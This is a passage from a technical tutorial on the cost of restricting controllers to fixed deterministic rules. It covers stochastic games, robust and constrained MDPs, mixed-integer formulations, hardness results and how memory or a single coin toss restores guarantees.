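The regulator wants a high average over a long period of unknown length. It can't guarantee more than 1/2, because a factory that tosses a fair coin every day holds every policy to that average. Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, presents the proof by Blackwell and Ferguson (1968) that the regulator can get as close to 1/2 as it likes. Simple policies don't come near it:

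- A deterministic regulator, with or without memory, raids on a day that the factory can foresee. The factory complies on that day and pollutes on all the others, so the average is close to 0.
- A memoryless regulator raids with the same probability every day. If the probability is zero, the factory always pollutes. If it is positive, the factory always complies, and sooner or later the regulator raids on a clean day and earns nothing from then on. The long-run average is 0 in both cases.
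- A regulator that uses only a clock has a separate probability for each day. Beyond some day, the chance that it will still make a raid is negligible. The factory complies until that day and pollutes afterwards.

In the discounted version, a memoryless policy is optimal and guarantees a discounted average of 1/2. With discount factor $\gamma$, the policy raids with probability $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$ each day, which is 1/101 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Against a factory that always complies, the regulator makes its raid after 101 days on average and earns nothing from then on. Someone who certified the policy from its discounted score would therefore report 1/2, even though its long-run average can be 0.

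Blackwell and Ferguson's policy keeps a count $m$ of clean days minus polluted days and raids with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m + M + 1)^2},$$

where $M$ is a whole number that the designer chooses. A factory that has complied a lot has already given the regulator many points, so a raid, which might end the good run, becomes less likely. Pollution makes a raid more likely, at a time when it has a good chance of success. With $M = 9$, the probability on the first day is 1%. If the factory always pollutes, the regulator raids by the tenth day at the latest and succeeds. If the factory always complies, the probability that a raid ever happens is only 10%, so the regulator averages 0.9. Against the worst possible factory, the guarantee is $M/(2M+2)$, or 0.45, and it approaches 1/2 as $M$ grows.

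The count has no upper limit, so this policy needs unbounded memory. In *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory*, Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman found a near-optimal policy with just two memory values, which it updates at random. But the policy also uses a clock, the number of the current stage, which grows without limit too. They report that a policy using only a clock or only finite memory is worthless.

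Much of the difficulty comes from an opponent who adapts. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) considers a factory that pollutes with the same unknown probability $y$ every day. The regulator can toss one fair coin at the start to decide whether to raid on the first day or never raid. Raiding earns $y$ on average and never raiding earns $1-y$, so the policy averages exactly 1/2 for every $y$. A factory that adapts would defeat this policy by complying on the first day and polluting from then on.

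### Two states that look alike

Even without an opponent, every fixed rule can fail a single requirement if the controller can't see the whole state. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan prove this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with an example that has two states and two actions. It can be pictured as a shuttle that runs between two platforms its sensor can't tell apart. At the east platform, going left takes the shuttle to the other platform and earns one unit, while going right runs it into a wall and loses one unit. At the west platform, the directions are reversed.

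A fixed rule must pick the same direction at both platforms. At best, the shuttle crosses once and then bumps into the wall at every step, forever. If it tosses a fair coin, it crosses on half of its steps. If it alternates between left and right, it bumps into the wall at most once, at the start, and crosses at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.9:

| Policy | Total reward | Expected bumps (discounted) |
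|---|---|---|
| Best fixed rule, lucky start | −8 | 9 |
| Fair coin | 0 | 5 |
| Alternating, unlucky start | 8 | 1 |
| Seeing the true state | 10 | 0 |

If the designer allows at most 5 discounted bumps, flipping the coin meets the limit but no fixed rule does. If the limit is 1, the shuttle needs memory to meet it. A fixed rule could meet either limit if the shuttle could see the true state, so here the hidden state reduces safety as well as reward. Singh and colleagues note that scaling up the payoffs makes all of these gaps in reward arbitrarily large.

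When states are hidden, there may also be no memoryless policy that is best for every sensor reading. Singh and colleagues give an example with four states and three readings, where the controller has only one real choice. Making one action more likely raises the value of one reading and lowers the value of another.

### Why tracking the possible states may not be enough

When only chance determines what the controller can't see, the controller can keep a belief (a probability for each possible state). For a single discounted reward, a deterministic rule that depends only on this belief is optimal. The shuttle could work this way, since each crossing or bump reveals which platform it is on.

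Against an opponent, the controller often has no probabilities to start from and knows only the set of states it might be in. Suppose a robot has two keys, and an opponent has secretly chosen which one fits a lock. Even the right key sticks on half of the attempts, so after a failed attempt either key may still be the right one, and the set of possibilities is unchanged. A deterministic controller that chooses based only on this set will try the same key forever. It can open the lock with probability one if it remembers which key it tried last and alternates, or if it chooses a key at random each time. Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, study this failure in general and show that deterministic controllers may need to remember more than the set of possible states.

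A controller may also have to remember its own random choices. Cristau and colleagues describe a game played in rounds of two steps. At the first step, the controller picks a or b while the opponent picks A or B. If the letters match, the controller wins by repeating its letter at the second step and loses for good by switching. If they don't match, a new round begins. The controller never learns whether the letters matched. It wins with probability one if it picks its first letter at random, remembers it and repeats it. If it picks at random at each step without remembering the result, the opponent can hold its chance of winning to one half. Software that draws random actions but doesn't record them could therefore lose a guarantee.

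### Uncertainty about the model

Often the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and wants a guarantee that holds for every model in some set, called the uncertainty set. This problem is called a robust MDP, and it works like a game in which an opponent sees the policy and then picks the worst model.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example that fits a pump with two buttons. One button fills a tank, which earns one unit, and the other does nothing. The controller doesn't know which button works, because the installer may have swapped the wires. After each attempt the tank empties and the controller chooses again. A rule that always presses the same button may never fill the tank, so its guaranteed reward is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing by a fair coin toss each time guarantees 2.37. A controller that always tries the same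 button first, sees whether it works and then sticks to the working one guarantees 3.84. If it chooses the first button by a coin toss instead, it guarantees 4.29. A controller that knew the wiring would earn 4.74.

How much the coin and the memory are worth depends on the uncertainty set:

| What the designer knows | Best fixed rule | Best memoryless coin | Best policy of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
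| Exactly one button works, every time | 0 | 2.37 | 4.29 |
| One button works with unknown probability $p$, the other with $1-p$ | 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Each button has its own unknown probability of working | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the worst model is $p = 1/2$. Both buttons are then equally good and there is nothing to learn, so memory is useless. In the bottom row, both buttons are dead in the worst model, so no policy can help.

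The bottom row is an (s,a)-rectangular set, in which the probabilities for each state-action pair vary independently of the others. For such sets some memoryless deterministic policy is always optimal, a known result restated in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026). The middle row is s-rectangular, meaning that the probabilities vary independently from state to state but may be linked between the actions in one state. If such a set is also convex, so that any blend of two possible models is possible too, a memoryless policy is enough but may have to randomise, according to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026). The top row isn't convex, because it allows $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ but nothing between them. For general sets, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that every optimal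 policy may need both randomisation and memory.

Later work has found more cases in which a fixed rule is enough. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) proves this for models in which all transition probabilities are known blends of a few unknown factors that vary independently. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) lists conditions under which deterministic policies are optimal for some s-rectangular sets.

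A designer can always enlarge an uncertainty set until it is (s,a)-rectangular, and a fixed rule is then optimal for the enlarged set. But enlarging the set can weaken the guarantee. For the pump, the enlarged set includes the case where both buttons are dead, even though the designer knows that one of them works, and the guarantee drops from 4.29 to 0. The fixed rule is optimal there only because no rule can guarantee more than 0. Fixed rules can also be hard to certify. Grand-Clément proves that for general uncertainty sets, computing the worst-case reward of a given fixed rule is NP-hard.

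### Adaptive opponents in practice

Real opponents rarely know the policy, but they can learn it. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo, Keniston and Singh, 2019) reports a randomised trial of checkpoints for drunk drivers in Rajasthan, India. Some police stations kept their checkpoint at the best location, and others rotated it among three. Rotation reduced night-time accidents by 17% and night-time deaths by 25%, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2021) studies audits of vendors who sold fish illegally in Chile, using mystery shoppers to track sales. Audits on a predictable schedule were less effective because the vendors learned how to get around them.

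Both trials support the case against predictable policies, though neither isolates the effect of randomization. Rotating checkpoints also cover more roads, which could explain part of the gain in Rajasthan. A driver who knew the schedule could avoid a checkpoint that rotated regularly as easily as a fixed one. Against people who learn slowly, a deterministic policy with some variety may provide much of the benefit of a random one.

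Randomising fails if the opponent sees the result of the toss before acting. If a lookout always tells the smuggler where the inspector is heading, the inspector catches nothing. If the lookout succeeds on a share $q$ of days, the inspector catches $(1-q)/2$ of the shipments, so she can meet a requirement to catch 40% only if the lookout succeeds on at most one day in five. A pseudo-random generator works as well as a real coin as long as the smuggler can't predict it.

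An opponent may also be able to read the controller's memory. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2025) studies this case in the Big Match. A controller with any fixed number of memory values cannot guarantee a payoff above zero there, even with a clock, whereas two values and a clock are enough to do better when the memory is secret. If the number of values can grow logarithmically with the number of steps, a controller with visible memory can do almost as well as possible in this game and every other finite game of this type.

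## Computing what the restriction costs

The delivery robot's choice was simple enough to work out by hand. For a model with thousands of states and known transition probabilities, a designer can find what a fixed rule costs by solving two optimisation problems and comparing the answers:

1. Add to the state anything missing that the limits depend on, such as the energy used so far.
2. Solve the linear program for the best policy, which may randomise.
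3. Solve for the best fixed rule.
4. Check whether each problem has a solution, and only then compare the rewards.

| Can any policy meet the limits? | Can a fixed rule? | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | none, because nothing meets the limits anyway |
| yes | no | the guarantee |
| yes | yes | the difference in reward, which may be zero |

If the linear program's solution assigns only one action to each original state, it is the best fixed rule, and the designer can skip the third step.

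### Forcing one action per state

The linear program can split the flow through a state among several actions, while a fixed rule has to send all of it through one. Dolgov and Durfee (2005), in *Stationary Deterministic Policies for Constrained MDPs with Multiple Rewards*, found the best fixed rule with a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. It keeps the objective, the flow equations and the limits, and adds a variable $\Delta(s,a)$ for each state and action. This variable is 1 if the rule may take action $a$ in state $s$, and 0 if not:

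$$\sum_a \Delta(s,a) \le 1, \qquad x(s,a) \le U\,\Delta(s,a), \qquad \Delta(s,a) \in \{0,1\}.$$

When $\Delta(s,a) = 0$, the second condition forces the flow $x(s,a)$ to zero. When $\Delta(s,a) = 1$, it has no effect, provided that the constant $U$ is at least as large as any flow under the best rule. In a discounted model, adding up the flow equations shows that the flows total $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $U = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is always large enough. For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 100.

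Without discounting, $U$ is harder to choose. For runs that end at a goal, Schmalz and Trevizan prove in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that $U = p^{-n}$ is large enough and that some models need a value this large. Here $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability and $n$ is the number of non-goal states. With $p = 0.1$ and 20 non-goal states, $U$ is $10^{20}$, and values this large cause rounding problems. If a solver treats 0.000001 as zero and $U$ is a million, a flow of up to 1 can pass through an action that is supposed to be switched off, so the supposedly deterministic policy may randomise. Many solvers also accept a constraint that at most one variable in a group may be non-zero, which makes $U$ unnecessary.

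If the designer added memory values $m$ to the state in the first step, a memoryless deterministic policy on the original states must ignore them. The program can enforce this by sharing one variable $\Delta(s,a)$ across all memory values, with the constraint $x(s,m,a) \le U\,\Delta(s,a)$ for every $m$. Giving each pair $(s,m)$ its own variable finds the best deterministic policy with that memory. Solving both versions shows how much of the loss comes from giving up memory and how much from giving up randomization. In the earlier five-state example with a checkpoint and a goal, memory alone recovers 0.5 of the lost 0.6, and randomization recovers the remaining 0.1.

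Schmalz and Trevizan give a small example of a loss in money. A vehicle has three ways to travel from A to B, and its expected fuel use and travel time must each be at most 5:

| Move | Money | Fuel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The best policy moves slowly with probability 0.6 and fast with probability 0.4, at an expected cost of 2.6. The only feasible fixed rule is to always move at medium speed, which costs 7. If the time limit were raised to 7, the vehicle could always move slowly at a cost of 1, so a designer who has to avoid randomizing should first ask whether the limit can be raised.

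### Sweeping the permitted risk

A comparison at one value of a limit can mislead, because the loss may be very different at a slightly higher or lower value. It is safer to repeat the comparison over a range. For the delivery robot, route a is on time on 50% of trips and always safe, while route b is on time on 60% and unsafe on 40%:

| Permitted unsafe trips | Best policy, on time | Best fixed rule, on time | Loss (points) |
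|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1% | 50.25% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5% | 51.25% | 50% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 52.5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 20% | 55% | 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 57.5% | 50% | 7.5 |
| 39% | 59.75% | 50% | 9.75 |
| 40% | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Each extra point of permitted risk lets the coin-tossing robot use route b a little more often. The robot with a fixed rule gains nothing until route b is allowed on its own, and then it gains ten points at once. The loss is therefore largest just below 40%.

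Any finite discounted model with one limit behaves similarly. As the limit loosens, the best fixed rule's reward rises in steps, while the best policy's reward rises continuously. The loss can only grow between steps, so it peaks just before a step.

Adding fixed rules adds steps. Suppose there is also a route c, which is on time on 54% of trips and unsafe on 20%. The coin-tossing robot gains nothing from c, because choosing a and b equally often is on time on 55% of trips at the same risk. But c is the best fixed rule for limits from 20% up to 40%, and at a limit of 30% it reduces the loss from 7.5 points to 3.5.

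With one limit, a designer can bound the loss before solving the mixed-integer program. The linear program has an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between two actions. Always choosing one of those actions in that state gives a fixed rule, and at least one of the two possible rules meets the limit, because the policy's expected cost lies between theirs. The loss is at most the difference between the optimal policy's reward and that rule's. With all three routes and a limit of 30%, the linear program mixes a and b, so the bound is 7.5 points. If a loss that large is acceptable, the designer can stop there. Otherwise, the designer must search over fixed rules to find route c.

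### Why the best fixed rule is hard to find

The feasible region of the linear program has no gaps or dents, so a solver can reach the best solution by moving to a better neighbouring one until none is left. Fixed rules are isolated points, and the best feasible one may be like route c, which no weighting of reward against risk would select. Listing them all is impractical, since a model with 100 states and two actions in each has $2^{100}$ fixed rules. Working backwards from the end of the run also fails, because whether the rule can take a risky action in one state without breaking the constraint depends on what it does in the others.

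*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) proves that deciding whether a fixed rule can meet a set of requirements is NP-complete, even with two requirements. The proof uses the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For example, suppose a dispatcher receives 12%, 20%, 32% and 36% of jobs from four districts and sends each job to one of two depots. A fixed rule sends all jobs from a district to the same depot.

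If the depots must receive at least 48% and 52% of jobs, the dispatcher can send the first and last districts to the first depot, since $12 + 36 = 48$. If they must receive at least 40% and 60%, no fixed rule works, because no combination of the four districts' percentages adds up to 40. The dispatcher can still meet these requirements by sending each job to the first depot with probability 0.4. With four districts, there are only 16 fixed rules to check, but each extra district doubles that number. Deciding whether any policy can meet the requirements takes polynomial time if policies may use randomness and memory and the number of requirements is fixed.

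An earlier proof concerns the best fixed rule under limits on discounted cost. Feinberg (2000), in *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles*, showed that this problem includes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a tour of a road network can visit every town exactly once and return to the start. The towns are states, the roads are actions, and the run starts in town 1. A fixed rule always leaves a town by the same road, so it either returns to town 1 every $k$ steps or never returns. If it returns, its expected discounted number of visits to town 1 is

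$$1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^k}.$$

With five towns and $\gamma = 0.9$, the number of discounted visits is 5.26 for a loop of two towns, 3.69 for three, 2.91 for four, 2.44 for all five, and 1 for a rule that never returns. A fixed rule therefore has exactly $1/(1-\gamma^5) \approx 2.44$ discounted visits only if it follows a full tour.

Finding the best fixed rule is hard even with one limit. Suppose the designer wants the fixed rule that minimizes discounted visits to town 1, subject to a minimum of $1/(1-\gamma^5)$. Any rule that returns to town 1 is feasible, so finding a feasible rule is easy, as it always is with one limit on expected discounted cost. But the best rule meets the limit with equality only if a full tour exists, so finding it would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

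A randomised policy can meet the limit exactly without a full tour, by mixing a short loop with a path that never returns. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) restates a theorem that every corner of the region with exactly the required number of visits is either a full tour or a mixture of this kind, which randomises in just one town. *Feasible bases for a polytope related to the Hamilton cycle problem* (Kalinowski and Mohammadian, 2019) notes that the Hamiltonian cycle problem is NP-complete even for one-way road networks of maximum degree two, so the best fixed rule is hard to find even with at most two actions per state.

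NP-hardness doesn't rule out methods that are slower than polynomial but much faster than checking every rule. Lower bounds that do rule out such methods often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. Those bounds lost their support in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis, as *The New York Times* (2026) reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026), adds that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. The NP-hardness results still stand because they never relied on the hypothesis.

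### What solvers manage in practice

Delgrange and colleagues tested mixed-integer programs on 13 benchmark problems from scheduling, planning and network protocols. The number of fixed rules often exceeded $10^{10{,}000}$. For each problem, they computed the trade-off curve of fixed rules, meaning the combinations of results that no other fixed rule improves on, to within 1% of each objective's range. They allowed two hours on eight processor cores. Some of their results were:

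| Problem | States | Objectives | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduling, small | 17 | 3 | 3 seconds |
| Job scheduling, larger | 117 | 3 | 34 minutes |
| Polling system, small | 233 | 2 | 6 seconds |
| Polling system, larger | 990 | 2 | 5 minutes |
| Mutual exclusion protocol | 1,795 | 3 | over 2 hours |
| Drone, small | about 200,000 | 2 | 7 minutes |
| Drone, larger | about 400,000 | 2 | 59 minutes |

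The number of states is a poor predictor of the time needed, since the job-scheduling problem with 117 states took about five times as long as the smaller drone problem. Narrowing the tolerance from 1% to 0.1% raised the time for the smaller drone problem from 7 minutes to 97.

For the small polling system, Delgrange and colleagues plot the curve for fixed rules beside those for less restricted policies. They show the loss only in the plot, but report that simple forms of memory noticeably improved the results. A deterministic policy that could change its memory once did better than one that recorded which targets it had visited. In their toy model with two targets, fixed rules reach the targets with probabilities 0.7 and 0.7, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, while a deterministic policy with memory achieves 1 and 0.8. If the specification requires at least 0.8 for both targets, no fixed rule meets it,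 but the policy with memory does.

Schmalz and Trevizan compared their search algorithm with an earlier one by Hong and Williams, which turns the limits into penalties and then lists fixed rules in order of penalised cost. On three printer-scheduling problems whose limits were hard to meet together, the earlier algorithm finished none of its 90 runs within 30 minutes, while one version of the new algorithm finished all 90. On printer problems where the best rule met the limits anyway, only the earlier algorithm finished. A designer who doesn't know which kind of problem they have may need to try both.

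### An approximation scheme that uses memory

McMahan gives a polynomial-time method for finding nearly optimal deterministic policies when there is one limit and the run has a fixed number of steps. The method looks for the cheapest policy that earns a required reward, and then for the largest reward whose cheapest policy fits the budget. It works as follows:

1. Add a value demand to each state, which is the expected reward that the policy still has to earn.
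2. In each state, choose an action and a new demand for every possible next state. The immediate reward plus the average of the new demands must be at least the current demand.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the lowest cost of meeting each demand from each state.
4. At the starting state, pick the largest demand that the policy can meet within the budget.

Without further changes, this would take exponential time. There can be exponentially many different demands, and even one choice in the second step contains a version of the knapsack problem. McMahan therefore sets the new demands for one next state at a time, keeping a running total, and rounds both the demands and the totals down to a grid of width

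$$\frac{\epsilon}{H(S+1)+1},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $S$ the number of states. Rounding down makes the demands easier to meet, so it can't raise the cost of meeting them. The rounding errors in the reward add up to at most $\epsilon$.

The resulting policy keeps to the budget exactly and earns within $\epsilon$ of the best deterministic policy. If no deterministic policy fits the budget, the method correctly reports this. The budget can apply to the expected cost, to the total cost of every run, or to the running total at every step. For $A$ actions and rewards of size at most $r$, the running time of the faster version grows as $H^5S^4Ar^2/\epsilon^2$. With 20 steps, 100 states, two actions, rewards up to 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this expression is about $6 \times 10^{16}$, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical use.

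McMahan's policies are deterministic but may depend on the history, so the method doesn't find the best fixed rule. Suppose the delivery robot sees the weather and then enters a loading bay, where it picks a route. Half of all days are wet, the weather doesn't affect the trip, and at most 20% of trips may be unsafe. The method can split a demand of 0.55 at the start into 0.6 on wet days and 0.5 on dry days. To meet these demands, the robot takes route b on wet days and route a on dry days. It is on time on 55% of trips and unsafe on exactly 20%.

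The loading bay is the same state in both cases, so this policy has memory, and the stored demand records the weather. The best fixed rule always takes route a and is on time on only 50% of trips. McMahan's result is still useful for comparison because no fixed rule can earn more than the best deterministic policy with memory. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023) addresses fixed rules directly, using an equation that links a constrained problem to its subproblems.

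The scheme also doesn't cover problems with two or more limits of these kinds, or with a limit on the share of runs that go wrong. McMahan notes that such problems have no efficient approximation in general, because even finding a feasible deterministic policy is NP-hard.

### When the computed loss is wrong

If a solver reports that the mixed-integer program is "infeasible", this shows at most that no fixed rule meets the limits. It would report "infeasible" for the dispatcher who must split jobs 40 to 60, even though a biased coin meets both requirements. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) defines feasibility over all policies, including those that randomise or use memory, so "infeasible" in that sense means that no policy of any kind meets the limits. Someone who solves only the mixed-integer program may therefore weaken a safety limit that another policy could have met.

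If $U$ is too small, the program can exclude every feasible fixed rule, so an infeasible result doesn't prove that no such rule exists. Schmalz and Trevizan call this dangerous because the user can't tell whether the model or the constant caused the infeasibility. One of their remedies is to increase $U$ until a solution appears, but this never stops if there is no solution.

The linear program can also wrongly return "infeasible" if the designer skips the first step. Its answer then covers only policies that depend on the listed states, and a policy that also depends on other parts of the history might meet the limits.

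A loss computed on a coarse model may come from the model rather than the restriction. Suppose the robot again starts at a random position along a one-metre dock, and at most 10% of trips may be unsafe. With the whole dock as one state, the best fixed rule loses 2.5 percentage points. With four equal sections, the best rule takes route b from one section and loses nothing. With ten, it can take route b from only two sections and loses half a point, so refining the model can increase the computed loss. A designer should therefore solve the problem at several resolutions before reporting a loss, using sections no smaller than the robot's sensor can distinguish.

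If the solver runs out of time, it usually returns the best rule found so far and an upper bound on what any fixed rule could earn. Subtracting that rule's reward from the linear program's reward gives the largest possible loss, and subtracting the upper bound instead gives the smallest. The designer should recompute the returned rule's costs directly from the model, as Delgrange and colleagues did with exact arithmetic for every rule their solver returned. This check confirms that a rule achieves its stated results, but it can't rule out a better one that the solver missed.

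## Restoring the guarantee with the least memory and randomness

When no fixed rule is good enough, a designer can add information to the state, randomize once at the start of each run, randomize in a few states, alternate between fixed rules on a schedule, or tighten the limit and accept less reward. The simplest remedy depends on whether the problem needs memory, randomness or both.

Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, use the example of a commuter during a rail strike. Cycling to work always takes 30 minutes. If the commuter tries the train, it runs with probability 1/4 and takes 10 minutes. Otherwise the commuter loses 5 minutes and has to choose again. The aim is to arrive within 40 minutes as often as possible and to keep the average trip short. If at least 90% of trips must be on time, the shortest average depends on what the commuter may use:

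| Allowed | Best policy | On time | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither memory nor coins | always cycle | 100% | 30 minutes |
| Coins only | cycle with probability 0.28 at each choice | 90% | 28.1 minutes |
| Memory only | try the train twice, then cycle | 100% | 27.8 minutes |
| Memory and a coin | on 75% of days always try the train, on the rest try it twice and then cycle | 90% | 25.7 minutes |

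Always trying the train takes 25 minutes on average, but is on time on only 87% of trips. If the average must also be at most 27 minutes, only the policy in the last row meets both requirements. No deterministic policy can, however much memory it uses.

### Adding what the requirement depends on

The commuter's model has two states, home and work, but whether a trip is on time depends on the minutes already lost. The designer can store the missing information as a memory value $m$ and pair it with the state. If $u$ is the rule that updates $m$ after each move, the product model has the transition probabilities

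$$P^{\times}\big((s',m') \mid (s,m),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } m' = u(m,s,a,s'), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

For the commuter, $m$ is the number of delays so far. After seven delays, 35 minutes have passed and even the train would arrive late, so the count can stop there, which gives eight versions of home. Work needs two versions, "on time" and "late", so the product model has ten states instead of two. "Try the train twice, then cycle" is a fixed rule on this model. The controller can use less memory than the model, because the rule only has to distinguish zero, one and two delays. The designer needs the other states to compare policies and calculate how often each is late.

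*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the same construction, with the total cost so far as the memory value. For a goal that unfolds over time, the memory value is the state of an automaton that checks the goal. The robot that must keep visiting stations A and B has three states (the hub and the two stations), and its automaton has two, which record the station the robot visited last. Two of the six pairs of robot and automaton states never occur, because the automaton always records a station when the robot arrives there. The product model therefore has four states, one more than the original.

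The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of things to track. Two budgets of ten whole units each need up to $11 \times 11 = 121$ memory values, and a third raises this to 1,331. *Multi cost bounded tradeoff analysis in MDP* gives a memory-efficient algorithm for checking objectives that involve several costs.

A designer may be able to reuse the update rule on other models. The rule for A and B depends only on the labels of the places visited, so it works on any map. Randour reports that in turn-based games without chance, if this kind of memory is enough for each player alone, it is also enough when they play against each other. This extends the earlier result for fixed rules, but it requires one update rule that works for all these games. For some goals, finite memory is enough in every one-player game, but the amount depends on the game, and a player facing an opponent may need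 infinite memory.

With the product construction, whether a policy is memoryless depends on what the state includes. Trying the train twice and then cycling requires memory if the state records only that the commuter is at home, but not if it also records the number of delays. A certificate for a memoryless policy should therefore list the state variables and where each is stored. If the delay count is stored in software and a restart erases it after the second delay, the controller will try the train up to twice more. If both attempts fail, the commuter then cycles and reaches work after 50 minutes.

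A larger state is the natural choice when a limit applies to every run or when a single goal depends on the past. It removes the need for memory but not for randomisation. On the ten-state model, the best policy for the 90% requirement still randomises in one state. When at home after two delays, it tries the train with probability 0.75 and otherwise cycles.

### One coin at the start

The commuter can also toss the coin before leaving, to choose between "always try the train" and "try it twice, then cycle". Main and Randour show that this approach works for any problem with $d$ payoffs, such as a reward and several costs, if each payoff has a finite expectation under every policy. Every policy then has the same expected payoffs as some random choice, made at the start, among at most $d+1$ deterministic policies. These deterministic policies may use memory.

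The proof plots each policy by its expected payoffs, as an earlier section did for two costs. Suppose there are two payoffs and a randomised policy's point lies some distance from every weighted average of the deterministic policies' points. A straight line then separates the point from those averages, so the randomised policy beats every deterministic one on some weighted sum of the payoffs. That is impossible, because the weighted sum is a single expected quantity, and some deterministic policy does at least as well on any such quantity. Points on the border of the set of averages need more care, since a line there may touch the set without separating the point from it. Main and Randour handle these points by maximising one weighted sum and using others to break ties.

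The number $d+1$ comes from geometry. With two payoffs, policies correspond to points in the plane, where any weighted average of a set of points lies in a triangle with corners in that set, so three policies are enough. If the policy only has to meet or exceed a target on each payoff, the designer can raise both targets together until they reach the edge of the achievable region, where two policies are enough. Main and Randour (2026) prove in a later version of the paper that, in general, $d$ policies are enough to meet $d$ minimums. That version also extends the theorem to controllers that can't see the whole state.

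For the commuter, let $p$ be the probability of choosing "always try the train". All seven attempts that could still get the commuter to work on time fail with probability $(3/4)^7 \approx 0.133$, so

$$\text{share on time} = 1 - 0.133\,p, \qquad \text{average minutes} = 27.8 - 2.8\,p.$$

To be on time on at least 90% of trips with an average of at most 27 minutes, $p$ can range from 0.29 to 0.74. A fair coin gives 93% and 26.4 minutes. Main and Randour (2024) set a stricter requirement of 95% in *A Single Dice Roll to Satisfy All Goals*, which narrows the range to 0.29 to 0.37. The commuter can then roll a die and, if it lands on a one or a two, always try the train.

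The theorem limits the number of policies in the mixture but not the memory that each one needs. In one of Main and Randour's examples, an agent earns one kind of reward until it switches for good to another, and the two have different discount factors. If the agent switches after $r$ steps, its totals are

$$1 + \frac{3^r}{4^{\,r-1}} \quad\text{and}\quad 2 - \frac{1}{2^{\,r-1}}.$$

No other policy does at least as well on both totals. If a specification sets its minimums at exactly the totals for $r = 10$, about 1.23 and 1.998, only the policy that counts to ten meets them.

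The finite-expectations condition also matters. Suppose an agent gains one unit for every step it waits, but loses everything if it never stops. Every deterministic policy earns a finite amount. A policy that waits 1 step with probability 1/2, 2 steps with probability 1/4, 4 steps with probability 1/8, and so on has an infinite expected gain, because each possibility contributes 1/2. The expected gain of a mixture of finitely many deterministic policies is always finite, though it can exceed any chosen number.

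### Keeping the riskier policy to the end

The drawback of flipping a coin at the start to choose a policy is that a run assigned the riskier policy keeps it even when a safer choice is available. After two delays, cycling would get the commuter to work in exactly 40 minutes, but on a day assigned to "always try the train", the commuter tries the train again and is late with probability $(3/4)^5 \approx 24\%$. The 10% limit on late trips still holds across all days, but the risk of being late on that day exceeds 10% after the second delay.

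How often the controller tosses the coin matters too. If the commuter works 220 days a year and tosses it every morning, they can expect about 22 late days a year. If they toss it once a year, they can expect about 29 late days in three years out of four and none in the other, which gives the same average. A manufacturer that draws a policy for each vehicle when it leaves the factory is doing the equivalent of tossing once a year, so some customers will have the riskier policy for the vehicle's whole life.

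The designer can postpone the toss until the policies in the mixture first disagree. The commuter's two policies both begin with two attempts at the train, so the commuter needs to toss the coin only after a second delay, which happens on 56% of days. This gives the same averages as a toss at the start, and is the policy that randomises in one state of the ten-state model. In their 2024 slides, Main and Randour report that any achievable combination of $d$ finite expected payoffs needs at most $d$ tosses along a run.

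Randomizing in a few states suits problems where the controller can't store anything and the limits apply to expected discounted costs, since memoryless policies are then enough. Randomizing at every visit also spreads the risk more evenly over time. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier sections makes 100 trips a day. If it chooses route b with probability 1/4 on each trip, it averages ten unsafe trips a day and rarely has more than 20. If it instead chooses one route for the whole day with the same probability, it still averages ten, but has about 40 on one day in four and none on the others.

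### Where a finite-memory policy randomises

A controller with finite memory can randomise its starting memory value, its actions or its memory updates. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, compare the results by asking which policies can produce the same probabilities over whole runs. Their examples need only one state and two actions, which can be called left and right. Consider three behaviours:

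- Repeated coin: toss a fair coin at every step to choose left or right.
- Single coin: toss a fair coin once, then always go the same way.
- Hidden coin: with probability 1/2 always go right, and otherwise toss a fair coin at every step.

| Where the controller randomises | Repeated coin | Single coin | Hidden coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start only | no | yes | no |
| Actions only | yes | yes | no |
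| Start and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Updates only | no | no | no |
| Updates, plus start or actions | yes | yes | yes |

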